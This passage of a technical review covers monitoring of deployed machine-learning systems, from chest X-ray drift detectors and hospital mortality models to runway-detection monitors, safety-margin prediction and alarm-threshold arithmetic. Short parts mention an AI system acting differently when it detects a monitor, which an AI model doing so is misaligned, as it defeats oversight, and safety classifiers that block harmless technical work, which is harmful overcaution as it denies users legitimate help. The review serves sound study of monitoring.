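An average score can also hide worse performance on individual diseases. When the researchers artificially raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for individual diseases changed more.

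The detector needed large batches of X-rays. With 4,000 images per batch, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but increases in inpatients or patients over 65 had to reach 30% before it detected them, a difference Kore and colleagues could not explain. An increase in male patients had to reach 40% at that batch size, and the detector never found it with 500 images. A large radiology provider may collect 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one may need months, and by then the alarm could be too late to help.

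A controlled experiment helps to explain how inputs can shift without harming accuracy. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, studied two public chest X-ray classifiers that describe each image by 1,024 features. For five diseases, the final layer computes the logits as

z = Wh + b

where h is the feature vector and W has five rows. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, so the logits stay the same. Such changes fill 1,019 of the 1,024 dimensions. Badea and colleagues shifted the features in one of these directions, by three different amounts in each classifier. A detector that used the features raised an alarm all six times, although no prediction had changed. A detector that used the logits raised none.

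The researchers also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring them or lowering the contrast. The feature detector raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit detector in 52%. Neither of the two feature signals predicted the rise in the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, better than a constant guess. The change in the average output probability predicted it best. But one of the feature signals was the best predictor of losses in AUROC, so the best monitor depends on which kind of error matters. Both classifiers were also less accurate than the researchers had required in advance, so these results are better evidence about what the signals measure than about how the monitors would perform in any hospital.

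### Hospital records in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto-area hospitals from January 2010 to August 2020. The model predicted daily whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The shift detector applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's outputs and needed no labels.

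BNP, D-dimer and troponin in the table are substances that laboratories measure in blood, mainly to diagnose heart failure, clots and heart damage respectively.

| Change | Alarm | Effect on the model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer BNP tests at one hospital | Yes | Down 0.12 for respiratory diseases and 0.26 for nervous-system diseases |
| Fewer D-dimer tests at the same hospital | Yes | Down 0.12 for respiratory diseases and 0.16 for digestive diseases |
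| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No | No figure in the main text |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes | Down 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older, up 0.07 for younger ones |
| COVID-19 | Only in April 2020 | A model with regular updates did better than an unchanged one |

The BNP and D-dimer cases are the clearest examples of an alarm that accompanied a real loss of accuracy. The hospital had changed how often it ran a test, which was enough to harm predictions for several groups of patients. (The dates are uncertain. The article places the BNP change in 2015 and the D-dimer change in 2018, then reverses them when it describes the periods it monitored.)

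After the move to academic hospitals, AUROC rose for younger patients but the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.26, so whether the model had improved depended on the measure.

The troponin upgrade is harder to interpret because the main text reports accuracy losses only for changes that raised an alarm. It is therefore unclear whether the upgrade was harmless or the detector missed a harmful change.

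Subasri and colleagues detected a data shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19 and Ontario's initial lockdown, using a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time. They detected no shift when they compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier data, probably because the longer comparison diluted this brief change.

Accuracy may have suffered for longer than the alarm lasted, in which case the alarm missed some of the harm. Subasri and colleagues report that, during the pandemic, a model they updated after each detected shift had an AUROC 0.44 higher than an unchanged one. That difference is hard to believe as a measure of the harm. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to chance, but they also report scores of 0.75 to 0.87 for it across several groups of diseases.

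### A monitoring service in two British hospital trusts

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial monitoring platform inside hospital networks. They ran two commercial X-ray applications on stored images from before September 2024, 898 at one National Health Service trust and 564 at another. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform. The team did not measure either application's accuracy, so an alarm in this study can't show that the application had got worse.

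The first monitor examined the images. A separate network turned each X-ray into a feature vector, and the monitor measured its distance from the average vector using Hotelling's T², which is essentially the squared Mahalanobis distance with a single class. It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first trust, or 8.7%. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of these had real image-quality problems, mostly poor patient positioning, but their breakdown by type of problem covers 66 images, which would be 85%.

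The share of flagged images is a poor measure of how common such problems are. The researchers drew 1,000 random resamples, found the distance that 10% of the images in each one exceeded, and set the threshold near the top of these values. A threshold like this flags slightly under 10% of almost any collection, whether or not it contains faulty images. The researchers had also selected images partly by whether they contained artefacts, and they don't report how many faulty images the monitor missed. The result does show that the most unusual images were usually worth reviewing.

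The second monitor used a version of CUSUM to track how often each application reported each finding, adjusted for the patient's age and sex. It produced four signals at the first trust. One application reported a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two changes in the aorta less often. The other reported masses in the middle of the chest more often. Each chart had a false-alarm probability of about 5%, and the researchers did not correct for running many charts. If each of the two applications had 20 findings, with one chart for increases and one for decreases in each finding, there would be 80 charts, and chance alone would produce about four signals.

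The third monitor tracked how often human readers accepted an application's output. At the second trust, the fitted acceptance rate rose from about 70% to more than 80% over ten sessions. Without correct labels, Luis and colleagues could not tell whether the readers had learned when to trust the application or had become less critical. Any operator who uses staff corrections in place of labels can likewise mistake fewer corrections for better accuracy.

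The platform kept its raw data for only 30 days. The researchers extracted the second trust's data too late and lost the results of the first two monitors there.

### Monitoring practice in medicine

Dolin and colleagues, who proposed the separate tests of data and performance, describe current monitoring of medical AI as "ad hoc, sporadic, and reactive". They cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. According to the paper, clinicians occasionally check average performance by hand, and patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline. Dolin and colleagues propose running tests with known error rates, then searching for the affected group of patients so that staff can collect labels where they are most useful.

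Their paper argues for better methods rather than surveying hospitals, but interviews suggest the same thing. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, participants commonly reported drift, and one described a model that worked well for one group of patients but failed on others.

Some institutions do routinely monitor their deployed AI systems. Luis and colleagues cite reports from the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and the diagnostics company Unilabs. The Mayo Clinic's programme includes daily, weekly and annual checks of usage, failures, data drift and user feedback.

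### Filters on language-model traffic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published alarm rates for its classifiers that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These figures are self-reported. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest version flagged 0.05% of exchanges in shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without affecting the replies.

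The first of the system's two stages is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses values the language model has already computed. It screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the second stage, which uses more compute. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms without blocking anyone. An earlier two-stage version, which used a small language model as its first stage, passed about 10% of traffic to the second.

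The 0.05% is a share of all traffic, so it limits the false-alarm rate but can't be used to work out the detection rate. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is a real attempt to obtain dangerous information. If the system detects 90% of these, the 0.05% is made up of 0.009% genuine alarms and 0.041% false ones. If it detects only 10%, the split is 0.001% and 0.049%. For evidence about detection, Cunningham and colleagues rely on more than 1,700 hours of attacks by people they recruited.

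The reported comparison is between 0.05% for the newer system and 0.38% for the previous generation, but the two figures measure slightly different things. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the 0.38% as an increase in refusals, and a later Anthropic summary specifies that these were refusals of harmless queries. The 0.05% also counts flags on harmful requests and on requests that the language model would have refused anyway. These extra flags make the newer system look slightly worse than it would on the old measure, so the improvement is probably real if the traffic was similar.

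An average false-positive rate over all traffic can hide much higher rates for particular users. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity and biology that block a request or divert it to an older model. In a guide, Anthropic calls them "deliberately conservative" and acknowledges that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model, reports that Claude's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. If the safeguards caused the whole drop, they intervened on more than a third of the questions. A scientist who asks similar questions at work could face far more false alarms than the average user. An Anthropic support page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but that statement includes no numbers.

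These classifiers look for specified kinds of harm. It is a separate question whether a language model also needs a detector for unfamiliar inputs. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that, in health care, whether data is in-distribution or out-of-distribution predicts performance much less well for language models than for traditional models. On this view, the risk has moved to prompts and workflows that staff have fitted too closely to one situation. The paper recommends monitoring a model's capabilities instead. If this is right, a detector trained on past prompts could raise alarms on new topics that the model handles well and miss familiar prompts that have stopped working.

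### NIST's review of monitoring

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected practitioners' views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The study is qualitative, so it records which problems people raised but doesn't measure how often detectors fail.

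Participants discussing drift asked how to tell when a model has become stale, how to set a baseline, and how large a deviation should trigger a review. They lacked good labelled data to compare outputs with, and some problems appear only after long and costly tracking. The passage on detecting drift relies partly on the paper by Dolin and colleagues, so its agreement with that paper is not independent confirmation.

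Rao and colleagues define security monitoring as measuring where a system may be vulnerable to attack or misuse. The only obstacle they list specifically under security is deceptive behaviour by the AI system itself, such as acting differently when it detects a monitor. They discuss how attacks and flaws are reported among the problems common to all monitoring. No central body receives reports, existing incident databases use different criteria, and participants were unsure where to report a model's misbehaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

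Other gaps affect both kinds of monitoring:

- There are no trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools, and participants didn't know whether anyone had assessed the commercial ones.
- Developers, hosting companies and the firms that use a model each see only part of the system.
- Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share.
- Human reviewers cannot easily keep up with a rapidly growing system, and qualified staff are hard to hire.

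### Selective publication, late labels and missed inputs

Companies choose which figures to publish, and they may be more willing to announce a low alarm rate than a detector's failure. Participants in the NIST workshops said that firms lack incentives to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. The published rates are therefore probably better than typical ones, though outsiders cannot estimate by how much.

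Even a company that published everything would often lack the correct labels, as *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) also notes of clinical settings. Subasri and colleagues predicted death within two weeks, which is relatively easy to check, but they still allowed for reporting delays when they updated their model. Software can extract labels from doctors' notes, but Kore and colleagues point out that the same drift may affect this software, in which case the labels would be wrong when the operator needs them.

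When a detector blocks an input, the model never produces an answer that someone could check, which leaves a further gap in the evidence. Shadow deployment avoids this, but the new detector doesn't protect users during the test.

Contaminated inputs that the detector misses are the hardest to study, because they look like ordinary inputs in its log. In a hospital, a doctor who reads the same X-ray may notice the error. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that this check disappears when software reports X-rays without a radiologist. Staff could still report harmful events, but they rarely do so for medical devices. The article suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software called normal.

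Such an audit can reveal missed errors, but finding rare ones takes a long time. If one "normal" report in 1,000 is wrong, radiologists have to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At a hospital where the software reports 500 normal X-rays a day and radiologists check 1% of them, this would take about 600 days.

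## Experiments with combined envelope monitors

Rules on an aircraft's position and attitude miss fog, and image statistics miss the network's mistakes on ordinary-looking images. Combined envelope monitors therefore run several checks on each input and accept the model's answer only if none raises an alarm.

### Three layers and their order

Dario and colleagues arrange the checks in three layers. The first compares measured conditions with the written limits of the ODD, using instruments such as satellite navigation for position and inertial sensors for attitude. Because the limits are explicit rules, engineers can verify them and authorities can certify them. Some measurements need processing before they can be checked against a limit. On the drone that Torens and colleagues flew, for example, the monitor has to calculate height above ground by subtracting the mapped terrain height from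 the altitude reading, so an error in the map would shift the altitude limits.

The second layer checks the raw input for OOD data. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple image statistics reveal sensor defects and changes in light or weather well, but miss new classes and subtle changes in content. Autoencoders are more likely to detect changes in content, though they may learn different features from the network they protect. Input checks don't depend on the model, which makes them easy to engineer but also means they give little information about whether this particular model will fail. Ferreira and colleagues consider them effective when the ODD is clearly defined and the model is reliably correct inside it.

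The third layer detects likely errors from the model's internal values or its output. It can raise an alarm on an image that looks normal, for instance if the detected runway vanishes for one frame and then returns. Ferreira and colleagues find no agreement on which internal values to monitor or how, because different methods do best on different datasets. In one of their earlier studies, several detectors performed poorly despite good results in the original papers.

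The ODD and OOD checks run first because they do not need the model's answer. Dario and colleagues put the ODD rules before the OOD check because they treat the training distribution as a region within the ODD. The order does not affect which images the system accepts, since an alarm from any layer rejects the image, but it can save computation and shows the operator which check failed first. This is useful because an aircraft outside its approach path needs a different remedy from one with a dirty lens.

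### Three safety measures

Dario and colleagues evaluate every layer by the model's errors, using three measures adapted from earlier work by Guérin and others. For n test images:

- safety gain = (wrong answers rejected) / n
- residual hazard = (wrong answers accepted) / n
- availability cost = (correct answers rejected) / n

Suppose a network is wrong on 20 of 100 images, and its monitor rejects 8 of those and 12 of the others. The safety gain is 8%, the residual hazard is 12% and the availability cost is also 12%. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the network's error rate, here 20%. A monitor that rejects every image has a residual hazard of zero, so the residual hazard means little without the availability cost.

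### Runway detection on uncorrupted images

The runway network is YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector. Dario and colleagues count a predicted box as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 70% of the total area the two boxes cover. An image counts as wrong if the network misses the runway or draws a false box.

Their ODD rules cover only the approach cone. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees of the centreline. The rules also limit roll, pitch and yaw. The OOD monitor (four image properties) and the box monitor (ranges of the network's logits) work as described earlier.

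The test used 2,212 synthetic images, and all figures in the table are shares of that total. Dario and colleagues left out the dataset's real landing footage because they had trained the network only on synthetic images, so the results do not show how the monitors would perform with a real camera.

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
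| ODD rules | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD monitor | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Box monitor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| ODD rules and OOD monitor | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |
| ODD rules and box monitor | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| OOD and box monitors | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

(The 20.2% does not quite fit the network's reported recall of 78.1%. Each image contains one runway, so if the network misses 21.9% of the runways, at least 21.9% of the images should count as wrong.)

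Using all three monitors reduces the dangerous images that the system accepts from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images, or from about 447 to 232. But the system also needlessly rejects about 688 images, 39% of those the network handled correctly.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because they consider the combined gain of 9.7% close to the sum of the individual gains. That sum is 12.7%, so the two figures are further apart than they suggest. Still, the monitors catch largely different errors, since the combined gain is close to the figure of about 10.2% expected if each monitor caught errors independently of the others.

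However, monitors can catch different errors from one another and still be poor at finding errors. Together, the three monitors reject 40.8% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would give a safety gain of 8.2%, not far below the 9.7% they achieved. The network is still wrong on 17.7% of the images that the system accepts.

The box monitor provides most of the selectivity, rejecting 20% of the wrong answers but only 8% of the correct ones. The ODD rules reject 23% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones, and the OOD monitor rejects 20% and 19%. Adding both to the box monitor rejects about 4.3 more correct answers for each additional wrong answer, compared with about 4.5 for random rejection at that point.

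This comparison slightly understates the value of the ODD rules. They are meant to keep the aircraft within the conditions for which its developers have evidence, and an operator may want an alarm outside those conditions even if the network would have been right. The network's error rate was 22.4% outside the approach cone and 19.6% inside it, so the rules had few additional errors to prevent in this test.

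Dario and colleagues consider the system's availability too low for safety-critical use. They also treat each image separately, so their figures don't show whether the lost frames were scattered or consecutive. A system might still land safely after losing scattered frames, but might not after losing the same number in a row.

### Fifteen corruptions

In their second experiment, Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption, each at three levels of severity, to the same 2,212 images. The position data stayed the same, so the ODD rules could not detect the corruption, and the experiment used only the other two monitors. The table again gives shares of all images.

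| Corruption | Wrong without monitors | Wrong and accepted, OOD monitor | Correct but rejected, OOD monitor | Wrong and accepted, box monitor | Correct but rejected, box monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small | 28.1% | 4.3% | 57.2% | 21.5% | 8.5% |
| Brightness, medium | 45.1% | 0.5% | 53.7% | 32.3% | 9.0% |
| Brightness, large | 60.5% | 0.0% | 39.5% | 40.1% | 9.8% |
| Defocus blur, small | 24.6% | 17.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 8.2% |
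| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 32.7% | 11.6% |
| Defocus blur, large | 61.6% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 48.6% | 15.4% |
| Fog, small | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 6.2% | 58.7% | 20.4% | 8.6% |
| Fog, large | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Frosted blur, small | 27.2% | 22.0% | 14.4% | 22.3% | 9.2% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
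| Frosted blur, large | 40.7% | 12.4% | 43.3% | 32.4% | 10.4% |
| Gaussian noise, small | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |
| Gaussian noise, medium | 60.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% | 56.3% | 14.6% |
| Gaussian noise, large | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

The OOD monitor leaves no errors in six of the 15 cases, but it does so by rejecting almost every image. Under mild Gaussian noise it rejects 99.8% of the images, although the network is right on 68.1% of them. In the other five cases it rejects every image. Dario and colleagues accept these rejections because such corruptions are rare in practice. That is reasonable for heavy noise, where the network is wrong on four images out of five. It is harder to justify for heavy fog, where the monitor rejects about 95% of the images and the network is right on 71%.

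Under medium frosted blur, by contrast, the network is wrong on 38.6% of the images, and the OOD monitor still accepts most of those errors. It rejects 19.4% of all images, about the same as the 19.1% it rejects without corruption. The blur nearly doubles the network's error rate but apparently barely changes how often the four image properties fall outside their limits. Adding the box monitor reduces the residual hazard only from 32.7% to 27.5%.

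Even when the OOD monitor reacts to a corruption, it does not reliably pick out the images the network gets wrong. In six of the ten cases where it accepted at least some images, it rejected a smaller share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones. The monitor can therefore help show that conditions have changed, but it is a poor guide to which answers to discard.

The box monitor catches few errors on corrupted images. Under heavy noise, the network is wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor catches the error on only 4.7% of all images. One likely reason is that the monitor checks the logits of each detected runway, so it has nothing to check when noise hides the runway and the network draws no box. This affects uncorrupted images too. The reported precision and recall imply about 484 missed runways and 260 false boxes, so the network drew no box in at least 224 images. A separate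 rule could raise an alarm when the network detects no runway but the aircraft's position means that one should be visible.

All 15 corruptions are forms of covariate shift. Dario and colleagues did not test semantic shift, such as a round landing pad, or adversarial inputs, so the experiment gives no evidence that either monitor would catch those. Ferreira and colleagues expect adversarial inputs to fool general-purpose monitors and recommend specific defences.

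### Flight tests with a drone

ODD rules were much more effective in Torens and colleagues' flight tests. In October 2022, a six-rotor drone made twelve flights over an airfield, looking for mannequins standing in for people. On six flights, the researchers deliberately broke at least one ODD limit. These flights included heights of 10 and 80 metres, speeds of 15 metres per second and a camera tilted by 45 degrees.

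The flights produced 6,993 images, and Torens and colleagues labelled a random sample of 587. In this sample, the detector found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its boxes were correct. For images taken within the ODD, these figures rose to 87% and 96%.

The results may differ from those of the runway test because the flights went far beyond the limits. People look much smaller from 80 metres than from the permitted 20 to 50, and a steeply tilted camera shows them from a different angle. The runway images outside the approach cone were apparently not much harder for the network than those inside. ODD rules can prevent many errors only if the model is less accurate outside their limits. Torens and colleagues set their limits using the available training data and engineering judgement. They do not report how many correct detections the rules discarded, so the loss of availability is unknown.

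To imitate a sensor fault, the researchers covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape for the last flight. The blur left brightness, saturation and entropy almost unchanged. The highest edge value with tape was 0.01 and the lowest without it was 0.1, so edges separated the two sets of images completely. This test covers only one fault on one flight, but it shows why an OOD monitor needs several image properties, because brightness, saturation and entropy would not have revealed the tape.

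Their system does not monitor the network's internal values. A safety switch treats the detector's boxes as trustworthy only if the ODD and OOD monitors both accept the image. He and Schumann, at NASA's Ames Research Center, combined a monitor with a camera system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline. According to Torens and colleagues, this monitor detects reduced performance and can switch to a different network or a conventional controller.

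### Monitors that learn where the model fails

Developers can learn the limits of a system's operational design domain (ODD) from its behaviour instead of writing them in advance. In *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, Torfah and Seshia define the ODD as the conditions under which using the model does not endanger the system. Their monitor uses a sequence of observations to predict exits from the ODD and does not need the network's internal values.

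They trained the monitor partly by counterexample-guided refinement and evaluated the approach on a driving case study. In general, this method repeatedly looks for cases that the current monitor gets wrong and uses them to improve it. A successful prediction gives the system time to respond before it leaves its ODD, whereas Dario and colleagues' rules take effect only after it has left. But the monitor can predict an exit only if the observations contain some sign of it. For example, a sequence of images may show fog thickening, but a tampered image can arrive without warning.

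In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) trained a monitor on degraded images. They started with 4,110 photographs of speed-limit signs and a classifier that was 98% accurate on them. They applied every combination of five levels of haze and five levels of blur, including none of each, which made 25 versions of every photograph, or 102,750 images.

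The classifier's accuracy on each of the 25 combinations determined that combination's safety level. In the paper's example, the car drives normally at 70% accuracy or above, limits its speed between 40% and 70%, and stops driving autonomously below 40%. Fifteen combinations fell into the top level, seven into the middle and three into the lowest. A second network, trained to predict the level from a single image, was right on 92% of test images.

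A monitor that always predicted "normal" would be right on 60% of the images. Vardal and colleagues also made the test easier by shuffling the degraded images before dividing them into training and test sets, so different versions of the same photograph almost certainly appear in both. The 92% result mostly shows that the monitor can recognise known levels of haze and blur on familiar photographs, not how it would handle snow or an unfamiliar sign.

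The label also describes a set of images rather than each individual image. If the classifier is 75% accurate under some combination of haze and blur, all images with that combination are labelled "normal", including the quarter it misclassifies. A monitor based on these labels estimates whether conditions are tolerable, so other checks are needed to catch individual errors.

This approach avoids one weakness of an ordinary OOD monitor. Dario and colleagues' heavy fog would count as "normal" under Vardal and colleagues' example thresholds, because the runway network is still right on 71% of the images. At least the developers then have to decide explicitly, as part of the system's safety analysis, whether 71% is safe enough for a landing.

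### Predicting a safety violation directly

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue that an OOD input is not necessarily dangerous, because the model may handle it correctly or the rest of the system may tolerate the model's mistake. They propose predicting violations of a safety rule instead of detecting OOD inputs.

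Their first example is a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. They changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these settings produced movements that were very improbable given the training data, but the controller still kept the pole within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart close to the centre. An OOD detector would have raised an alarm in these cases, although no violation followed. Other settings, especially stronger gravity, did cause failures.

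For a vehicle, their monitor predicts the next five positions from the last five and calculates the smallest safety margin:

ρ̂ = min over future steps and obstacles of (predicted distance − required distance)

Suppose a small car must stay 0.3 metres from the walls, and the predicted distances are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.45 metres. The smallest margin, ρ̂, is 0.1 metres, so the predicted path is safe. Because predictions can be wrong, the monitor uses an allowance C for error and raises an alarm if ρ̂ < C. With C set to 0.15 metres, it would raise an alarm here.

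The monitor sets C from its recent errors using adaptive conformal prediction. C is the level that a share δ_t of past errors exceeded, and after each step

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

where δ is the target rate of misses, γ is the step size, and e_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded C and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues use δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. A miss therefore lowers δ_t by 0.0045, which makes the allowance larger, and a success raises it by 0.0005. One miss balances nine successes, so in the long run about one error in ten exceeds the allowance, whatever the distribution of inputs.

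This guarantee is weaker over a short run. Over T steps, the average probability that the allowance is sufficient is at least 0.9 − 21/T, which is 79.5% for a run of 200 steps. Because the guarantee is an average over time, it also permits misses to cluster in difficult places such as sharp corners, where Lin and colleagues observed sudden drops and where a collision may be most likely.

They also retrain the position predictor on cases where it made large errors. The table shows their results in two simulations. In one, a small car measures its distance from the walls with laser beams, and in the other, a race car shares the track with other cars.

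| Change | Method | Violations predicted | Alarms that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser beams missing | Prediction only | 48% | 100% |
| | With allowance | 56% | 92% |
| | With allowance and retraining | 94% | 76% |
| Strong noise in the beams | Prediction only | 79% | 97% |
| | With allowance | 96% | 61% |
| | With allowance and retraining | 98% | 79% |
| Up to five other cars instead of one | Prediction only | 82% | 71% |
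| | With allowance | 97% | 54% |
| | With allowance and retraining | 98% | 59% |

The 94% figure applies to a monitor already trained on runs with missing beams. When the fault first appears, 56% is the better estimate. With five other cars, about four in ten alarms are false even after retraining. The experiments compare several ways of handling prediction errors but do not include an OOD detector, so they do not measure how much better direct prediction is than OOD detection.

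Lin and colleagues also assume the monitor has the exact positions of the vehicle and every obstacle, which limits how far the method can replace OOD detection. If the landing aircraft gets the runway's position from its camera, a foggy or tampered image can corrupt the monitor's input too. A predicted path may then look safe because the monitor has the wrong position for the runway. Direct prediction suits systems with another reliable source of position, while other systems still need a separate check on the input.

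Combining the two approaches could reduce unnecessary alarms. Ferreira and colleagues cite research on a car's obstacle detector, whose mistakes endanger the car only at certain speeds and distances. A monitor could therefore allow more uncertainty on an empty road than close behind another vehicle. They consider this kind of refinement promising but found no work that had applied it to machine learning monitors.

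### Designs for language-model agents

An agent is a language model that can take actions, for example by using software tools or controlling a robot. Its operating conditions include permissions as well as physical limits. A position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), gives the example of a robot that is able to move through a crowded hospital corridor but isn't allowed to at certain hours. In the paper's design, an operational layer estimates the current situation and checks it against the ODD. The layer blocks any planned step that would take the system outside the ODD, and triggers a fallback if the system is already outside it.

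The check always gives the same verdict for the same estimate, which makes decisions easier to audit, but it can repeat the same mistake if the estimate is wrong. An agent that answers customers' letters might be barred from giving refunds above a certain amount. Software can check the amount exactly, but deciding whether a letter is a genuine complaint requires interpreting text, possibly with another model that an attacker can mislead.

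*Assured autonomy* (2025), a conceptual paper on generative AI, describes an agent's freedom by measurable dimensions such as which actions it may take, how quickly it acts and how people can override it. Developers should expand this freedom only when each dimension has a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and a person responsible for handling problems. For the customer-service agent, the signal could be the share of letters unlike past ones. If that share rose above a set level, the agent would pass its drafts to a named supervisor instead of sending replies itself.

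Both papers argue for a design, but neither reports an experiment like the runway test that measures how much each layer improves safety and reduces availability. The closest experiment is probably Deep and colleagues' test of combined defences, but those defences protected secrets in the model's instructions and did not check whether an agent was still within its ODD.

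## Alarm thresholds, responses and official requirements

Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day and 1,000 of them are contaminated, so ε is 0.1%. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 40% raises 400 genuine alarms and 49,950 false ones a day, so only 0.8% of its alarms are genuine. A stricter threshold might lower the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 20%. The detector would then raise 200 genuine alarms and 999 false ones a day, so about 17% would be genuine.

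The arithmetic is easier to follow with odds. If D is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

odds that an alarm is genuine = ε/(1 − ε) × D/F

Before an alarm, the odds that an input is contaminated are 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies these odds by 8 at the looser threshold and by 200 at the stricter one. For half of the alarms to be genuine at a detection rate of 20%, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.02%, or one false alarm per 5,000 ordinary inputs.

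The stricter threshold detects half as many contaminated inputs as the looser one, but it may stop more of them in practice. If a person needs 30 seconds to check an alarm, the looser threshold creates about 420 hours of work a day, enough for 52 people on eight-hour shifts, while the stricter one creates 10 hours. A team with time for only 1,199 checks would find about 10 contaminated inputs by checking random alarms from the looser threshold, and 200 by checking alarms from the stricter one.

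### Choosing a threshold from costs

Let C_m be the cost of missing a contaminated input and C_f the cost of a false alarm. Leaving aside the cost of handling genuine alarms, the average cost per input is

ε(1 − D)C_m + (1 − ε)F·C_f

This cost is lowest if the detector raises an alarm whenever the probability of contamination exceeds C_f/(C_f + C_m). For example, if a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%.

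The table shows this rule applied to the same million inputs, assuming that ordinary scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that contaminated scores follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Cheapest threshold | Genuine alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.45 | 7 | 4 | 63% |
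| 10 | 3.30 | 96 | 480 | 17% |
| 100 | 2.15 | 440 | 15,700 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 841 | 158,600 | 0.5% |

An alarm threshold can be well chosen even if most of the alarms it produces are false, because the best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is no worse, the detector should raise almost no alarms, but if a miss is 100 times as bad, the operator should accept that 97% of alarms are false.

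The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. If it makes a landing system wait for the next camera frame, it delays the system by a fraction of a second. If it makes the aircraft abandon the landing, it uses fuel and time and adds some risk of its own. This harm is the lost availability from the runway test, weighted by its consequences. One detector can therefore have several thresholds, such as a low one for checking another frame and a much higher one for aborting the landing.

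Missed detections also vary in how much harm they cause. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, criticise papers that equate "out-of-distribution" with "unsafe". They give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling may make its network very uncertain, although the colour is irrelevant to the task. If a model handles three quarters of contaminated inputs correctly, failing to flag one causes, on average, a quarter as much harm as an error.

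Hodge and colleagues also warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and lead operators to distrust it. The formula above doesn't account for these effects. Extra false alarms can make genuine alarms less useful. For example, if reviewers start to ignore half of the alarms, a detector that flags 40% of contaminated inputs stops only 20% of them.

The consequences of false alarms and misses are often hard to quantify, particularly when a miss could kill someone. Hodge and colleagues recommend at least writing a measurable target into the system's specification (a false-positive rate of X% at a true-positive rate of Y%) instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". The specification should also name the kinds of contaminated input that Y covers, because detection rates differ so much between them.

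### How a threshold goes out of date

A low false-alarm rate is hard to set accurately. If developers use 10,000 validation inputs to set a rate of 0.1%, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores. The true rate could easily be half the intended rate or nearly double it.

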